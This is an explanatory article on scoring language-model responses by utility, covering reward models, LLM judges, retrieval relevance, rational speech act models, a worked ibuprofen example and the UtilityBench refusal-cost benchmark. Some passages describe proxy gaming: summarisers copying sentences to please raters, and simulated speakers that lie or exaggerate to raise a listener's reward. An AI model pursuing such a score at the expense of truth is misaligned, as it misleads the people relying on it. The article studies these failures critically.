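# Scoring Language Model Outputs by Utility, and How Well the Scores Track Human Value

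## What a utility score for a text is

A utility score for a text is a single number meant to express how good the text is for someone. In work on language models, the score usually rates a response to a particular prompt. The prompt is the text the user gave the model, and the response is the whole text the model returned. The score depends on both, because the same paragraph about train times may be very useful to one person and useless to another who asked about something else.

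Developers use these scores in three ways. They rank responses, and they rank models by averaging the scores of their responses over many prompts. They generate several responses to the same prompt and show the user the one that scores highest. They also train models to make high-scoring responses more probable.

The word "utility" has two older meanings. For moral philosophers such as Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill, it was close to well-being, something worth maximising. In modern economics, it is mostly a set of numbers that summarises what a person would choose. Discussions of scoring text still use both meanings, and the two can rank responses differently, since a reader may well choose the response that does her less good.

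### Ordinal and cardinal utility

In economics, a utility function assigns a number *u* to each option so that *u*(*a*) > *u*(*b*) exactly when a person prefers *a* to *b*. For a finite set of options, such a function exists if the person's preferences are complete and transitive. Preferences are complete if, for any two options, the person either prefers one or is indifferent. They are transitive if a person who prefers *a* to *b* and *b* to *c* also prefers *a* to *c*. Someone who preferred *a* to *b*, *b* to *c* and *c* to *a* would have no utility function, because *u*(*a*) would have to be greater than itself.

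If a commuter prefers the train to the bus and the bus to walking, the scores 3, 2 and 1 represent this order, and so do 100, 2 and 1. If the scores are ordinal, only the order matters, so the two sets are equivalent. If they are cardinal, the relative sizes of the gaps also matter, so the two sets describe different preferences. In the first set, the gap between the train and the bus equals the gap between the bus and walking. In the second, it is 98 times as large.

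The difference matters when the commuter has to choose between gambles. Suppose the commuter can have the bus for certain, or toss a coin for the train or a walk. The toss is worth (3 + 1) / 2 = 2 on the first set of scores, the same as the bus. With the second set, the toss is worth 50.5 and the bus 2, so the commuter should toss. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave axioms under which a person's choices among gambles determine a cardinal scale of this kind. Even a cardinal scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding 10 to every score, or doubling them all, leaves the gaps between scores in the same proportion, so it means nothing to call the train "three times as good" as walking.

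For text, the distinction matters when scores are used for more than ranking. A language model rarely returns the same response twice, so it is described more exactly as a policy, a rule that gives each possible response to a prompt a probability. Each prompt is then a gamble over responses. Picking the best of several responses requires only their order, but training a policy to raise its average score also depends on the size of the gaps between scores, because they determine whether a large chance of a slightly better response outweighs a small chance of a very bad one.

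### A question about ibuprofen

In the running example, which is invented, a woman who takes tablets for high blood pressure asks a language model whether she can take ibuprofen. Answer A is short and plain; it advises against ibuprofen and suggests paracetamol. Answer B is long, warm and well laid out, but it wrongly assures her that ibuprofen is safe. Answer C only tells her to see a doctor. The marks below, also invented, run from 0 to 1 and cover relevance (whether the answer deals with her question), coherence (whether its parts fit together), appropriateness (whether its tone and manner suit her and the situation) and accuracy.

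| Answer | Relevance | Coherence | Appropriateness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: short, advises against | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| B: long and warm, wrongly "safe" | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| C: "see a doctor" | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.0 |

The accuracy marks are based on real medical advice. *NSAIDs and blood pressure medicines*, from the New Zealand health information service Healthify, tells people on blood-pressure medicines to avoid non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs (NSAIDs), the group that includes ibuprofen. The risk is greatest when people combine an NSAID with a diuretic and either an ACE inhibitor or an angiotensin receptor blocker, two common types of blood-pressure tablet, because the combination can damage the kidneys. Britain's National Health Service (NHS) stops short of a ban in *Cautions with other medicines*, which advises people to tell a doctor about blood-pressure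 medicines before starting ibuprofen. The NHS's *Ibuprofen for adults (Nurofen)* recommends trying paracetamol first. The American *2025 High Blood Pressure Guideline* (Jones et al., 2025) recommends avoiding NSAIDs taken by mouth or otherwise absorbed through the body "when possible", and keeping paracetamol below 4 grams a day.

So A matches the official advice and B contradicts it, but the answer depends partly on which tablets the woman takes, and her prompt leaves that out. Rivasi, Menale and colleagues (2022), in *The Effects of Pain and Analgesic Medications on Blood Pressure*, report that NSAIDs seem to interfere most with ACE inhibitors, angiotensin receptor blockers and diuretics, and less, if at all, with calcium antagonists. They also call the evidence on paracetamol and blood pressure weak and controversial, although doctors commonly treat paracetamol as the safer choice. Answer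 A deserves its 1.0 as a statement of current advice, and C's referral to a doctor, though unhelpful, has some justification.

A score's target is what it ought to measure. For these answers, a natural target is the benefit to the woman, meaning that her pain eases and her kidneys are not harmed. Nobody can observe that benefit when the answers are scored, and often nobody observes it later. People can instead obtain a proxy, a measurable number that stands in for the target, such as a mark from a rater (a person who judges responses), a click on a thumbs-up button, or the output of a scoring program. A rater who knows nothing about drug interactions could reasonably put B first. The resulting score would accurately reflect that rater's opinion but would be a poor guide to what happens to the woman.

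### Reward models and LLM judges

Two kinds of automatic scorer produce most of these proxies. One is the reward model, which developers train on human or machine judgments to output a utility score for any prompt and response. *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method. Developers collect pairs of responses to the same prompt and record which one the rater preferred. They then fine-tune a language model until the preferred response in each pair tends to get the higher score. The training infers the raters' overall notion of goodness from their choices, so nobody has to list in advance what makes a response good.

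An LLM judge is a general-purpose language model used to score or compare responses. The developer gives it instructions, often with a rubric (a written list of criteria), along with the prompt and one or more responses. The judge returns a score or a verdict, sometimes with reasons. This requires no new preference data, and a developer who wants to measure something else can rewrite the instructions in an afternoon. It is harder to determine what standard the judge applies, because that standard comes partly from the instructions and partly from the judge's earlier training, which the developer may not have been involved in.

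A reward model's training data compare responses to the same prompt, so only the difference between two scores for one prompt has a guaranteed meaning. If we added 5 to the score of every possible answer to the ibuprofen question and left all other prompts alone, the scores would fit the data equally well. In theory, then, we can't tell from a score of 2 on one prompt and 1 on another which user got the better answer. In practice, the scale seems less arbitrary. Hasanaliyev and colleagues took 4,000 prompts, drew 32 responses to each from five language models, and averaged the scores that a reward model gave. They then used a simple linear model to predict these averages from the prompt alone. With one of their reward models, the predictions accounted for between 46% and 59% of the variation on held-out prompts, depending on the language model. They speculate that reward models develop something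 like a common scale because they are trained on many prompts with only a few responses to each. That regularity is useful, but it doesn't show that equal scores mean equal benefit to different users.

### The score and the model's own preferences

Hasanaliyev and colleagues point out that a reward is "a property of text, not of a generative model". The same reward function could score a letter from 1850. Whether a language model has preferences or a utility function of its own is a separate question, though the shared vocabulary makes the two easy to confuse.

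The forum discussion *Does a LLM have a utility function?* briefly covers the main positions. One participant says the model's utility function is in the training code and ranks the most likely next token highest. (A token is a word or a piece of one, the unit in which language models produce text.) Others reply that this confuses the training signal with a goal. Training uses the objective to adjust the model's parameters, but after deployment the parameters are frozen and the objective no longer affects what the model does. On this view, the relevant question is whether the system is optimising anything when it is used. Another participant treats a utility function as a description that is useful only if it gives a shorter account of how a system decides, and not every way of deciding has the structure this requires.

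These are opinions, not backed by measurements, and scoring a text does not require deciding which is right. If researchers established that a model had stable preferences, answer B would be no more or less useful to the woman with high blood pressure. But the participant who answered yes raises the practical question of whether the probability a language model already assigns to every passage could also serve as the passage's utility score, which would save a great deal of work.

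### Why a model's probability for a passage is not its utility

A language model gives each token a probability in view of the tokens before it. The probability of a whole response *y* to a prompt *x* is the product of these:

P(*y* | *x*) = P(*y*₁ | *x*) × P(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) × … × P(*y*ₙ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ₋₁)

One defect of the formula is that it penalizes long responses regardless of quality, because each additional token multiplies the product by a number no greater than 1. If each token has probability 0.9, a response of 20 tokens has a probability of about 0.12, and one of 200 tokens has a probability of less than one in a billion. Averaging over tokens removes this penalty. The usual average is perplexity, which is low when the model assigns high probability to each token of a text.

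Correcting for length leaves a deeper problem, which is that highly probable text can be repetitive. Researchers documented this in 2019 with models that are now obsolete. Many systems of the time looked for the most probable text, using methods such as greedy decoding, which takes the most likely token at each step, and beam search, which keeps several promising beginnings and extends them all. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, gave OpenAI's GPT-2 the opening of a news story about unicorns in the Andes and ran a beam search with 32 beginnings. The continuation soon got stuck repeating the name of a Mexican university. With 64 or more beginnings, the search tended to end the text straight after the prompt. They also found that each time a phrase recurred, the model's probability of repeating it again went up.

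Choosing tokens at random in proportion to their probability did not solve the problem, because it produced incoherent text. Holtzman and colleagues attributed this to the many thousands of improbable tokens, which are rare individually but together are chosen often. They proposed nucleus sampling, which at each step keeps only the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities reach a threshold *p* in total, rescales those probabilities and draws from the set. They also found that human-written text was less probable than the output of beam search and more probable than the output of unrestricted sampling. Probability therefore cannot serve as a utility score, because its best value is somewhere in the middle and a higher utility score has to mean better text.

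Scoring a text by how close its perplexity is to that of human writing doesn't reliably measure its quality. *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* (2022) includes a generation method designed to produce low-quality text with the same perplexity as human text.

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) argued in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* that changing how tokens are chosen doesn't fix the underlying problem, which is that training for likelihood gives too much probability to repetition and frequent words. They added a penalty for these during training, and human evaluators then preferred ordinary beam search on the retrained model to nucleus sampling. So some of the gap between probability and quality came from flaws in the models' probabilities that retraining could fix.

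Better probabilities would not close the gap between how likely a text is and how useful it is. A model that predicted human writing perfectly would give a common mistake the probability with which people make it. If most of what people wrote about ibuprofen and blood pressure were wrong, the wrong answer would be the more probable one. The essay *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation* uses the phrase "Likeable, not likely" to make the same point, that a model trained to imitate a body of text must imitate the bad parts along with the good.

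Likely text is closer to good text in some tasks than in others. *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* notes that searching for likely text works very well for translation, where the input leaves little room for choice, but fails in open-ended writing. Advice to a patient falls somewhere between translation and open-ended writing.

### The first learned scores

If probability doesn't measure quality well enough, a developer can write a formula for quality or learn one from people. Earlier work mostly used written formulas, such as BLEU for translation and ROUGE for summaries, which count the wording a text shares with a human reference. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) considered such programmed rewards poor proxies for many goals and learned a reward from people instead.

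They showed raters four continuations of a text and asked for the best. They then fitted a reward model *r* by treating the chance that a rater picks continuation *b* as

e^*r*(*x*, *y*_b) / Σᵢ e^*r*(*x*, *y*ᵢ)

With two options instead of four, this is the Bradley-Terry model, still the standard way to turn comparisons into scores. Adding the same constant to all four scores doesn't change the fraction, so the zero point is arbitrary. The team set the zero point and unit by convention, rescaling the scores to have mean 0 and variance 1 on the original model's output. They then trained GPT-2 to produce higher-scoring text, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

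For matters of style, this took surprisingly little data. After 5,000 comparisons, raters preferred the trained model's continuations to the original model's 88% of the time when the aim was positive sentiment and 86% when it was vivid physical description. Raters also preferred the sentiment version to a model trained on the output of an automatic sentiment classifier, 77% to 23%. This last result is the most informative because it compares a score learned from people for the task with a ready-made substitute.

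The method was harder to apply to music. Between November 2019 and January 2020, *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation* applied the published code to tunes in a text notation, using about 7,400 ratings. In blind comparisons, the trained model's tunes won 93 times out of 210, or 44%. The suspected cause was too few ratings. An earlier attempt failed because the code gave a fixed score of −1 to any sample without a full stop in the right place, which is a sensible check for English sentences. Tunes in this notation rarely contain full stops, so every tune scored −1 and the model had nothing to learn from.

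In Ziegler and colleagues' summarising experiments, models trained on 60,000 comparisons mostly copied whole sentences from the article, skipping irrelevant openings. Raters preferred these summaries to ones written by people, but not to the article's first three sentences. The instructions told raters to penalise inaccuracy but didn't mention copying, which is an easy way to be accurate. Some raters may also have treated copying as a quick sign that a summary was correct. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that when the same pool of raters supplies the training data and the final evaluation, a good result shows that the model has fitted the raters' judgments, but doesn't show whether those judgments capture what people care about.

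## Deciding what the score should measure

Before scoring the three ibuprofen answers, someone has to decide whose benefit the score measures, which effect of the text counts towards it, and when to judge that effect. Developers often make these decisions without discussing them. For example, a developer who pays raters to compare two responses on a screen has chosen to measure the raters' opinion of the text on a first reading. That choice and its alternatives each have advantages.

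### Whose utility

The user is the obvious person to judge what an output is worth, because she has the problem and knows things about it that nobody else does. Cooper argued in *On selecting a measure of retrieval effectiveness* (1973) that a user's own estimate of what a search system's results were worth would be a nearly ideal measure if anyone could quantify it properly. The sequel, *On selecting a measure of retrieval effectiveness part II* (1973), expresses this estimate as the number of "utiles" (dollars, for instance) that users would have given up to use the system. Cooper conceded that nobody could run this procedure as it stood, and looked for substitutes that rest on plausible simplifying assumptions.

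The woman with high blood pressure might well pay most for B just after reading it, because it tells her what she hoped to hear. In *Is User Satisfaction a Hobgoblin?*, Soergel replied to Cooper that satisfaction was the wrong thing to estimate, and that utility should mean how much better the user performs her task. They also disagreed about recall, the share of all relevant documents that a search finds. Cooper thought it had no importance on its own, while Soergel thought it unimportant or even harmful in many searches but vital in others. For example, a lawyer may be satisfied with the three precedents a search found and still lose the case because of a fourth that it missed.

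Raters can know more than the user does; a pharmacist, for example, would not put B first. A paid rater will also mark thousands of responses by the same standard, which few users would do. Keith van Rijsbergen's textbook chapter *Evaluation* accepts relevance judgments from panels of experts because it considers people's disagreements too small to invalidate experiments. Mizzaro's history *Relevance* (1997) reports some evidence for this from Lesk and Salton in 1968. Users and outsiders agreed only 30% in their judgments, yet the choice of judge did not change how retrieval methods compared. Raters' errors may therefore cancel out over many requests, but a rater can still misjudge the answer an individual user receives.

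Outsiders do less well with single documents. In *Leveraging LLMs to Evaluate Usefulness of Document*, Wang, Xuan and colleagues (2025) compared labels from outsiders and from an LLM judge against searchers' own ratings of usefulness. They told the judge what the searcher needed and why, how long the searcher had spent on each document, and the order of the clicks. The judge first picked out the documents that deserved the top mark of 4, then the 3s among the rest, and so on down. Its labels matched the searchers' ratings more closely than the outsiders' labels did. Wang and colleagues attribute the outsiders' shortfall to a "situational disconnect", meaning that outsiders judge how well a document matches the topic without knowing the searcher's situation. If so, what the judge knows about the user may matter more than who the judge is.

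The developer also has a legitimate interest in what the score measures. It pays for every response and is legally and reputationally responsible for it, so a score that ignores expense and risk will favour responses that the developer cannot afford or defend. Developers also choose the score, so it is arguably more honest to state their interest as a separate quantity than to let it influence the instructions for raters without being acknowledged.

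The argument for counting harm to third parties is that a response can serve its user perfectly at someone else's expense. Suppose a restaurant owner asks for twenty convincing negative reviews of a competitor. The owner would score a skilful response very highly, and so would a rater asked how useful it was to the owner. The harm falls on the competitor, who takes no part in the exchange, so measuring the owner's utility more carefully would not capture it.

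### Relevance and utility in information retrieval

A score based only on the text is stable because every reader sees the same text and anyone can score it again. Developers also have far more control over what their model writes than over what a reader does next. Researchers in information retrieval, the study of finding documents that answer a request, have used such scores the longest. Their usual standard is topical relevance, or how well a document's subject matches that of the request.

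William Cooper's definition of 1971 was stricter. In the account that *Evaluation* gives, Cooper turns a yes-or-no question into two statements, one for each answer. A stored sentence *s* is logically relevant if, for one of those statements *r*, there is a set of stored sentences *M* such that

*s* ∈ *M*, *M* entails *r*, and *M* without *s* does not entail *r*.

The set must also be minimal, meaning that every sentence in it is needed for the inference. For example, "Ibuprofen is an NSAID", "People on blood-pressure tablets should avoid NSAIDs" and "She takes blood-pressure tablets" together entail that she should avoid ibuprofen. The conclusion doesn't follow if we drop any of them, so all three are logically relevant. A document is relevant if it contains at least one relevant sentence.

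But she already knows which tablets she takes, so the third sentence is no use to her. The definition also doesn't require the stored sentences to be true. B's claim that ibuprofen is safe for people on her tablets would entail an answer to her question, so it is as relevant as the correct advice. Cooper used "utility" for the wider notion, which depends on such things as how accurate, credible and recent a document is. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Relevance*, date the distinction to the 1971 paper. Mizzaro finds it stated explicitly in the two 1973 papers, along with the argument that evaluators should use utility.

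In 1973, Patrick Wilson wrote of "situational relevance", which depends on the user's goals and what the user already knows. In 1974, Manfred Kochen defined a function that gave each document a utility for a given user and request, but he noted that it left out the user's situation, which may change what the user prefers. Saracevic (2007) later described relevance as a relation between information and a context, and included topicality and utility among the properties on which that relation may rest. Relevance and utility are compatible on this view, but someone still has to say which property a given score reflects.

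Researchers accepted utility as a goal more readily than they used it in practice. Mizzaro cites David Ellis's 1984 "paradox of relevance": the closer people come to the relevance they care about, the less they can measure it. Topical relevance is easier to label, so researchers kept training systems mainly to improve it. Evidence at the time suggested that this was a mistake. In studies from the early 1990s that Mizzaro describes, Louise Su compared 20 measures with users' own judgments of how successful their searches were overall. Seven correlated with success, but precision, the share of retrieved documents that are relevant, did not. Web search companies later estimated usefulness from clicks and the time people spent on a page.

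The distinction has returned with systems that retrieve documents for a language model to use in writing an answer. A researcher can measure how useful a document is to the model by running the model with and without the document and checking whether the answer improves. Zhang and colleagues consider this kind of utility easier to measure than utility to a person. It still varies between models, because a document can help one model and add nothing for another that already has the information. It also depends on which other documents the model is given.

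Even studies of utility tend to end up measuring relevance. In *An Iterative Utility Judgment Framework Inspired by Philosophical Relevance via LLMs*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2024) had language models draft an answer, use the draft to pick useful passages, and repeat. On one collection, this raised the score of a now outdated ChatGPT model from about 55 to 63 out of 100. But the collection had no labels for utility, so the team counted a passage as useful if people had given it the highest relevance grade, which was reserved for passages containing the exact answer. The experiment therefore measures how well a model finds answers, and it would count a passage as useful even if the reader already knew the answer.

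### What an utterance is worth to its listener

Between the words and the reader's actions lies what the reader comes to believe. A score for belief suits a writer who means to inform an adult and leave the decision to her. Pragmatics, the branch of linguistics that studies how people convey meaning in context, has formulas for this in the rational speech act framework. Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021), in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*, start from a literal listener who hears an utterance *u* and discards every state of the world *s* in which *u* is false:

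P_L(*s* | *u*) ∝ P(*s*) × ⟦*u*⟧(*s*)

Here P(*s*) is the listener's prior belief, and ⟦*u*⟧(*s*) is 1 if *u* is true in *s* and 0 if not. The utility of the utterance, for a speaker who knows that *s* is the case, is its informativeness minus its cost:

U(*u*; *s*) = log P_L(*s* | *u*) − C(*u*)

The cost C(*u*) measures effort, for example by the utterance's length. The model's speaker chooses utterances with probability proportional to e^(αU), so a larger α makes the speaker choose the highest-utility utterance more consistently.

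Scontras and colleagues illustrate this with a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. A speaker must point out the blue circle with one word. "Circle" leaves the listener certain, so its informativeness is log 1 = 0. "Blue" leaves two candidates, so its informativeness is log 0.5, or about −0.69. If both words take equal effort and α = 1, the speaker says "circle" two times out of three and "blue" the rest. If "circle" took 0.69 more effort to say, the two words would have equal utility. "Green" is false of the blue circle, so the listener gives that object a probability of zero and, in this version, the word's utility is minus infinity however little effort it takes to say.

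When a speaker is uncertain of the facts, the utility depends on how closely the listener's beliefs end up matching the speaker's. The model measures this with Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. *Conversational Implicatures* (2025) considers using the same measure to compare the listener's beliefs before and after the utterance. Scoring text by that change in belief would be dangerous. If the woman had half suspected that ibuprofen was risky, B's false assurance could move her beliefs further than A's confirmation, and B would score higher.

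Speakers have aims besides informing people, and politeness is one that the framework can represent. Erica Yoon and colleagues did so with a social term, which in its simplest form gives

U(*u*; *s*) = φ log P_L(*s* | *u*) + (1 − φ) Σ P_L(*s*′ | *u*) V(*s*′) − C(*u*)

The sum runs over the states *s*′ that the listener might believe, and V(*s*′) is how much she would like each to be true. The weight φ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the speaker cares about informing her. Suppose a friend has baked a cake of quality 2 on a scale from 1 to 3, and V is simply the quality. "All right" is true only of a 2, so it scores 0 for information and 2 for kindness. "Good" is true of a 2 or a 3, so it scores −0.69 for information and 2.5 for kindness. At equal cost, the speaker says "good" more often than "all right" once φ falls below about 0.42. "Good" is true, but it leaves the friend with too high an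 opinion of the cake. A developer who wants a score to credit B's warmth needs something like V, and must also defend a value for φ.

None of these formulas can tell important facts from trivial ones. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2021), in *Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions*, imagine a friend about to step into a busy street. Telling the friend about a passing cloud could be exactly as informative as mentioning the oncoming car. They therefore score an utterance by what the listener does after hearing it:

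U(*u*) = Σ π_L(*a* | *u*) R(*a*, *w*)

The sum is over the actions *a* available to the listener, π_L is the probability that the listener takes each one after hearing *u*, and R(*a*, *w*) is the action's value in the actual world *w*. The argument for this target is that beliefs can't be observed and change nothing until someone acts on them.

Sumers and colleagues compared the different targets in a simulated game. Each of the nine objects in the game is worth the value of its colour plus the value of its shape. The listener sees three objects and picks one without knowing these values. The speaker knows the values but may send only one message, such as "blue is worth −2", which the listener takes as literally true. One version of the speaker maximises true belief, another maximises the chance that the listener picks the best object, and a third maximises the listener's expected reward.

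| Speaker's aim | Messages that are true | Listener picks the best object | Reward in this choice | Average reward if the listener applies the message to any choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True belief | 100% | 50% | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Best action | 33% | 77% | 1.18 | 0.49 |
| Expected reward | 36% | 74% | 1.28 | 0.52 |

The speakers who aimed to guide the listener's action more than doubled the listener's reward, mostly by exaggerating or saying false things. In other choices, the same messages left the listener slightly worse off than the truth would have. When Sumers and colleagues had the reward-maximising speaker consider a wider range of choices that the listener might face, it became more truthful. The listener in the game never grows suspicious, so the game overstates how well lying works. Even so, a score for text that counts only the immediate decision can reward useful falsehoods.

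Some readers aren't making a decision. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) scores answers to "why?" questions by the reward the listener can expect from acting on them, and it cautions that the decision problem may be very abstract. Allowing abstract problems keeps the theory general but makes R harder to fill in, since there is no natural number for what someone gains by understanding why the sky is blue.

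### The decision value of the three answers

The ibuprofen question does involve a decision, so the formula applies to it directly. The figures here are invented for easy arithmetic. Pain relief is worth 5 with ibuprofen and 4 with paracetamol. Taking ibuprofen with her tablets carries a 10% chance of a harm valued at −100. Ibuprofen is therefore worth 5 − 0.1 × 100 = −5 to her, paracetamol 4, and taking nothing 0. Without advice she would take the ibuprofen.

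If she does whatever the answer says, A leads her to take paracetamol, which is worth 4. She would otherwise have had −5, so A's gain is 9. C sends her to a doctor and she takes nothing in the meantime, for a gain of 5. B doesn't change what she already meant to do, so its gain is 0. B therefore comes last despite having the best marks for relevance, coherence and appropriateness, while C, the unhelpful referral, does fairly well.

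Very little of this sum came from the text. Each row below changes one fact about the woman and leaves the answers unchanged.

| Situation | Gain from A | Gain from B | Gain from C |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| She already meant to take paracetamol | 0 | −9 | −4 |
| She cannot take paracetamol | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| A persuades her only half the time | 4.5 | 0 | 5 |
| The chance of harm is 0.5% | −0.5 | 0 | −4.5 |

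If she already meant to take paracetamol, every gain falls by 9 and the order stays the same. What she would have done without advice shifts the score of every answer to a prompt by the same amount, so it matters only when we compare answers to different prompts. A reward model's training data leave a similar constant undetermined. The other changes do affect the order. Whether A has any advantage over C depends on her options. Whether A's plain style helps or hurts depends on her response, since good advice that she ignores is worth nothing. The chance of harm depends on which tablets she takes. Ibuprofen is worth 5 − 100*p*, where *p* is the chance of harm, so it beats paracetamol when *p* is below 1% and beats taking nothing when *p* is below 5%.

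The sum also has the flaw that appeared in the game with coloured objects. An answer that said a single ibuprofen tablet was certain to destroy her kidneys would lead her to choose paracetamol, just as A does, and would earn the same 9.

### When to judge

Readers' immediate judgments are quick to collect and available for every response. For some texts, such as jokes and letters of condolence, they are also the right measure in principle, because these texts do most of their good while someone is reading them.

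Outcomes depend partly on luck, so asking readers how things went after they followed advice can give a misleading score. If 100 women follow B, about 90 of them get their full relief of 5 and come to no harm. Asked a week later, they would rate B above the 4 that women got from following A. The problem shows only in the average over all 100, which is still −5, and calculating that average requires hearing from the ten who were harmed. For a single case, a well-informed judge who reads B and scores it by its expected consequences would give a better answer than the outcome would.

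Waiting months to score a response can be justified because some harms are slow, and only time shows whether a student has kept what an explanation taught. Mizzaro treats time as one of the dimensions of relevance, because a document can be useless to a reader today and useful once she has learned enough to understand it. But a longer wait gives other causes more time to affect the outcome. The response may also have changed the reader's standards. Someone persuaded by a response to change careers may be glad of it a year later partly because a year in that career has changed what they want, so it isn't obvious that their later judgment is better.

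### UtilityBench: giving errors different costs

Decision values need facts about the reader that a developer seldom has. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UtilityBench*, take a cruder approach that works on a large scale, which is to estimate how bad it would be for an ordinary person to rely on a wrong answer to each question. Their test has 15,000 questions. Half have checkable answers and come from 17 existing datasets in fields such as medicine, law and coding. The other half lack the information for a definite answer or contain a contradiction, so the model ought to decline, ask for clarification or correct the premise; all of these count as refusals. A response earns

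- +1 for a correct answer, or for refusing a question that calls for refusal;
- −*L* for a wrong answer, where *L* is the cost of error for that question;
- −*C* for refusing a question that has an answer, with *C* normally set at 2.

To set the costs, Lei and colleagues showed LLM judges from several model families four questions at a time and asked for which of them a wrong answer would do the most harm, and for which the least. They fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the choices, which gave each question a severity η, and converted it to a cost:

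*L* = 2 × e^(η − median η)

The comparisons determine the ratios between the penalties for errors, but setting the median penalty to 2 is a choice. It makes an error on the median question twice as bad as a correct answer is good, in line with psychological findings that people weigh losses about twice as heavily as gains. The penalties range from 0.07 to about 105, with a mean of 5.1.

A model that has probability *p* of being right about an answerable question can expect *p* − (1 − *p*)*L* from answering and −*C* from refusing. It should therefore answer when

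*p* ≥ (*L* − *C*) / (1 + *L*)

At the highest penalty, the model needs to be 97% sure to justify answering. At the median penalty of 2, the threshold is zero, so even a wild guess is at least as good as an unnecessary refusal. The overall score, UtilityAUC, ranks a model's responses by its confidence and replaces those below a cut-off with refusals. It averages the utility as the cut-off moves from keeping no responses to keeping all of them, then rescales the result so that 0 is the worst possible and 1 the best. For the main comparison of 20 models, the team had no usable confidence figures and recorded only whether each model had answered.

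Higher accuracy did not always mean higher utility. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 75% of the answerable questions correctly, more than any other model, but its utility score was 0.730, slightly below the 0.735 of the older GPT-5, which got 61% right. Gemini 3.6 Flash had the highest utility, 0.823, with 62% right. Letting models reason at length before answering raised accuracy by between 7 and 18 percentage points in the four models tested. It also made them attempt more questions that they should have refused, and their utility changed by between −0.06 and +0.03. A prompt reminding models that they could refuse helped all four models that received it. A prompt to weigh the risk first did better than this reminder for only one of them.

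These results reflect differences in refusal more than the severity of errors. Half the questions call for refusal, and Gemini 3.6 Flash refused 92% of those, compared with 62% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Lei and colleagues find that GPT-5.6 Sol loses most in fields where errors are more serious, but a score that weighted all errors equally would also have penalised its readiness to answer. The ranking also depends on *C*. It is fairly stable for values between 0.5 and 4 but changes substantially from 16 upwards. Lei and colleagues interpret *C* as the cost of handling the user's follow-up request, for instance through customer support, so the score reflects the operator's interests as well as the user's.

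Human choices partly support the judges' ranking. Twenty-five graduate students made the same kind of choices for 1,500 of the questions, and their ranking correlated with the judges' at 0.71, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Lei and colleagues attribute much of the remaining disagreement to facts missing from the questions, such as what the user already knows, what alternatives they have, and whether somebody will catch the error in time.

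The scores for the ibuprofen answers depend heavily on how the test's makers label the question. If they label it answerable, A earns 1, C loses 2 and B loses *L*. If they decide that nobody can answer without knowing which tablets she takes, C earns 1, while A and B both lose *L*. The scheme's penalties vary with the harm, but every correct answer earns the same +1, so good advice about kidneys counts for no more than naming the capital of Peru.

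### Whether people have a utility function to measure

All of these proposals assume that outcomes have definite values for the user. Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll and colleagues dispute this in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024). They argue that a utility function describes people poorly, partly because some things people value may be incommensurable, meaning that they can't be measured on a common scale.

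A standard argument from philosophy shows why that would rule out a utility function. Suppose the woman has to choose between a drug that stops her pain but leaves her drowsy around her grandchildren, and one that leaves her clear-headed but in some pain. She prefers neither. If she were exactly indifferent, taking a pound off the price of the first drug would make her prefer it, but many people in her position would still have no preference. A utility function that gives the two drugs equal values, and gives the first a higher value when it is cheaper, must also rank the cheaper version above the second drug. Her preferences are incomplete, so no assignment of numbers fits them.

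Zhi-Xuan and colleagues raise two further objections, which would hold even if everyone's preferences were complete. First, a preference shows that someone chose one answer over another but not why, whereas words such as "honest" and "tactful" also give the reason. Second, expected utility theory requires only that preferences be consistent, so it doesn't rule out a user who consistently prefers flattery or one who wants those twenty fake reviews.

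One reply is that a utility function can be a useful model of a person even if it isn't a fact about them. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* treats people as approximately maximising expected utility, as psychology, economics and computer science have long done. A parameter sets how reliably they choose the best option, and the model doesn't require them to have a table of values in their heads. The woman doesn't need a precise figure for kidney damage either. In the original calculation, A beats C as long as paracetamol has any value, and C beats B as long as the harm subtracts more than 50, so figures of 60 and 6,000 give the same order.

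This defence works where the options are far apart. The order of the two painkillers above depends entirely on how much alertness she would give up for less pain, and she has no settled answer to that. Ranking them would attribute to her a preference she doesn't have. A scorer could at least report such cases as unranked, but not if it gives each response a single number.

The reply also does not address the objection that preferences are the wrong target. Even a perfect model of what someone prefers would not show that a response ought to satisfy those preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems meet standards suited to their social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and that everyone with a stake negotiate those standards. This would give third parties a say from the start. A developer could still score responses by how well they meet the standard. None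 of the three ibuprofen answers asks which tablets she takes, which would be a fault in a pharmacist's advice, but the decision values did not reflect it.

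## Choosing the criteria: relevance, coherence, appropriateness and accuracy

Developers seldom know enough about a reader to calculate what an answer is worth to her, so most split "good" into narrower criteria that a rater or an LLM judge can score from the text, like the four columns of scores for the ibuprofen answers. Each criterion is easier to judge than how much good the answer will do her, and separate scores show what is wrong with a poor response. However, the developer has to decide which criteria to include and what each one means.

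### Where the lists come from

One of the oldest lists of criteria comes from the philosopher Paul Grice, who argued in 1967 that people in conversation assume the other speaker is cooperating. He grouped what they expect under four headings, now known as Grice's maxims. Quantity means giving as much information as the conversation needs and no more. Quality means saying only what you believe and have evidence for. Relation means being relevant, and Manner means being clear, brief and orderly. These maxims cover relevance, accuracy and much of coherence. They omit tact, although Grice mentioned "Be polite" as an example of a further maxim.

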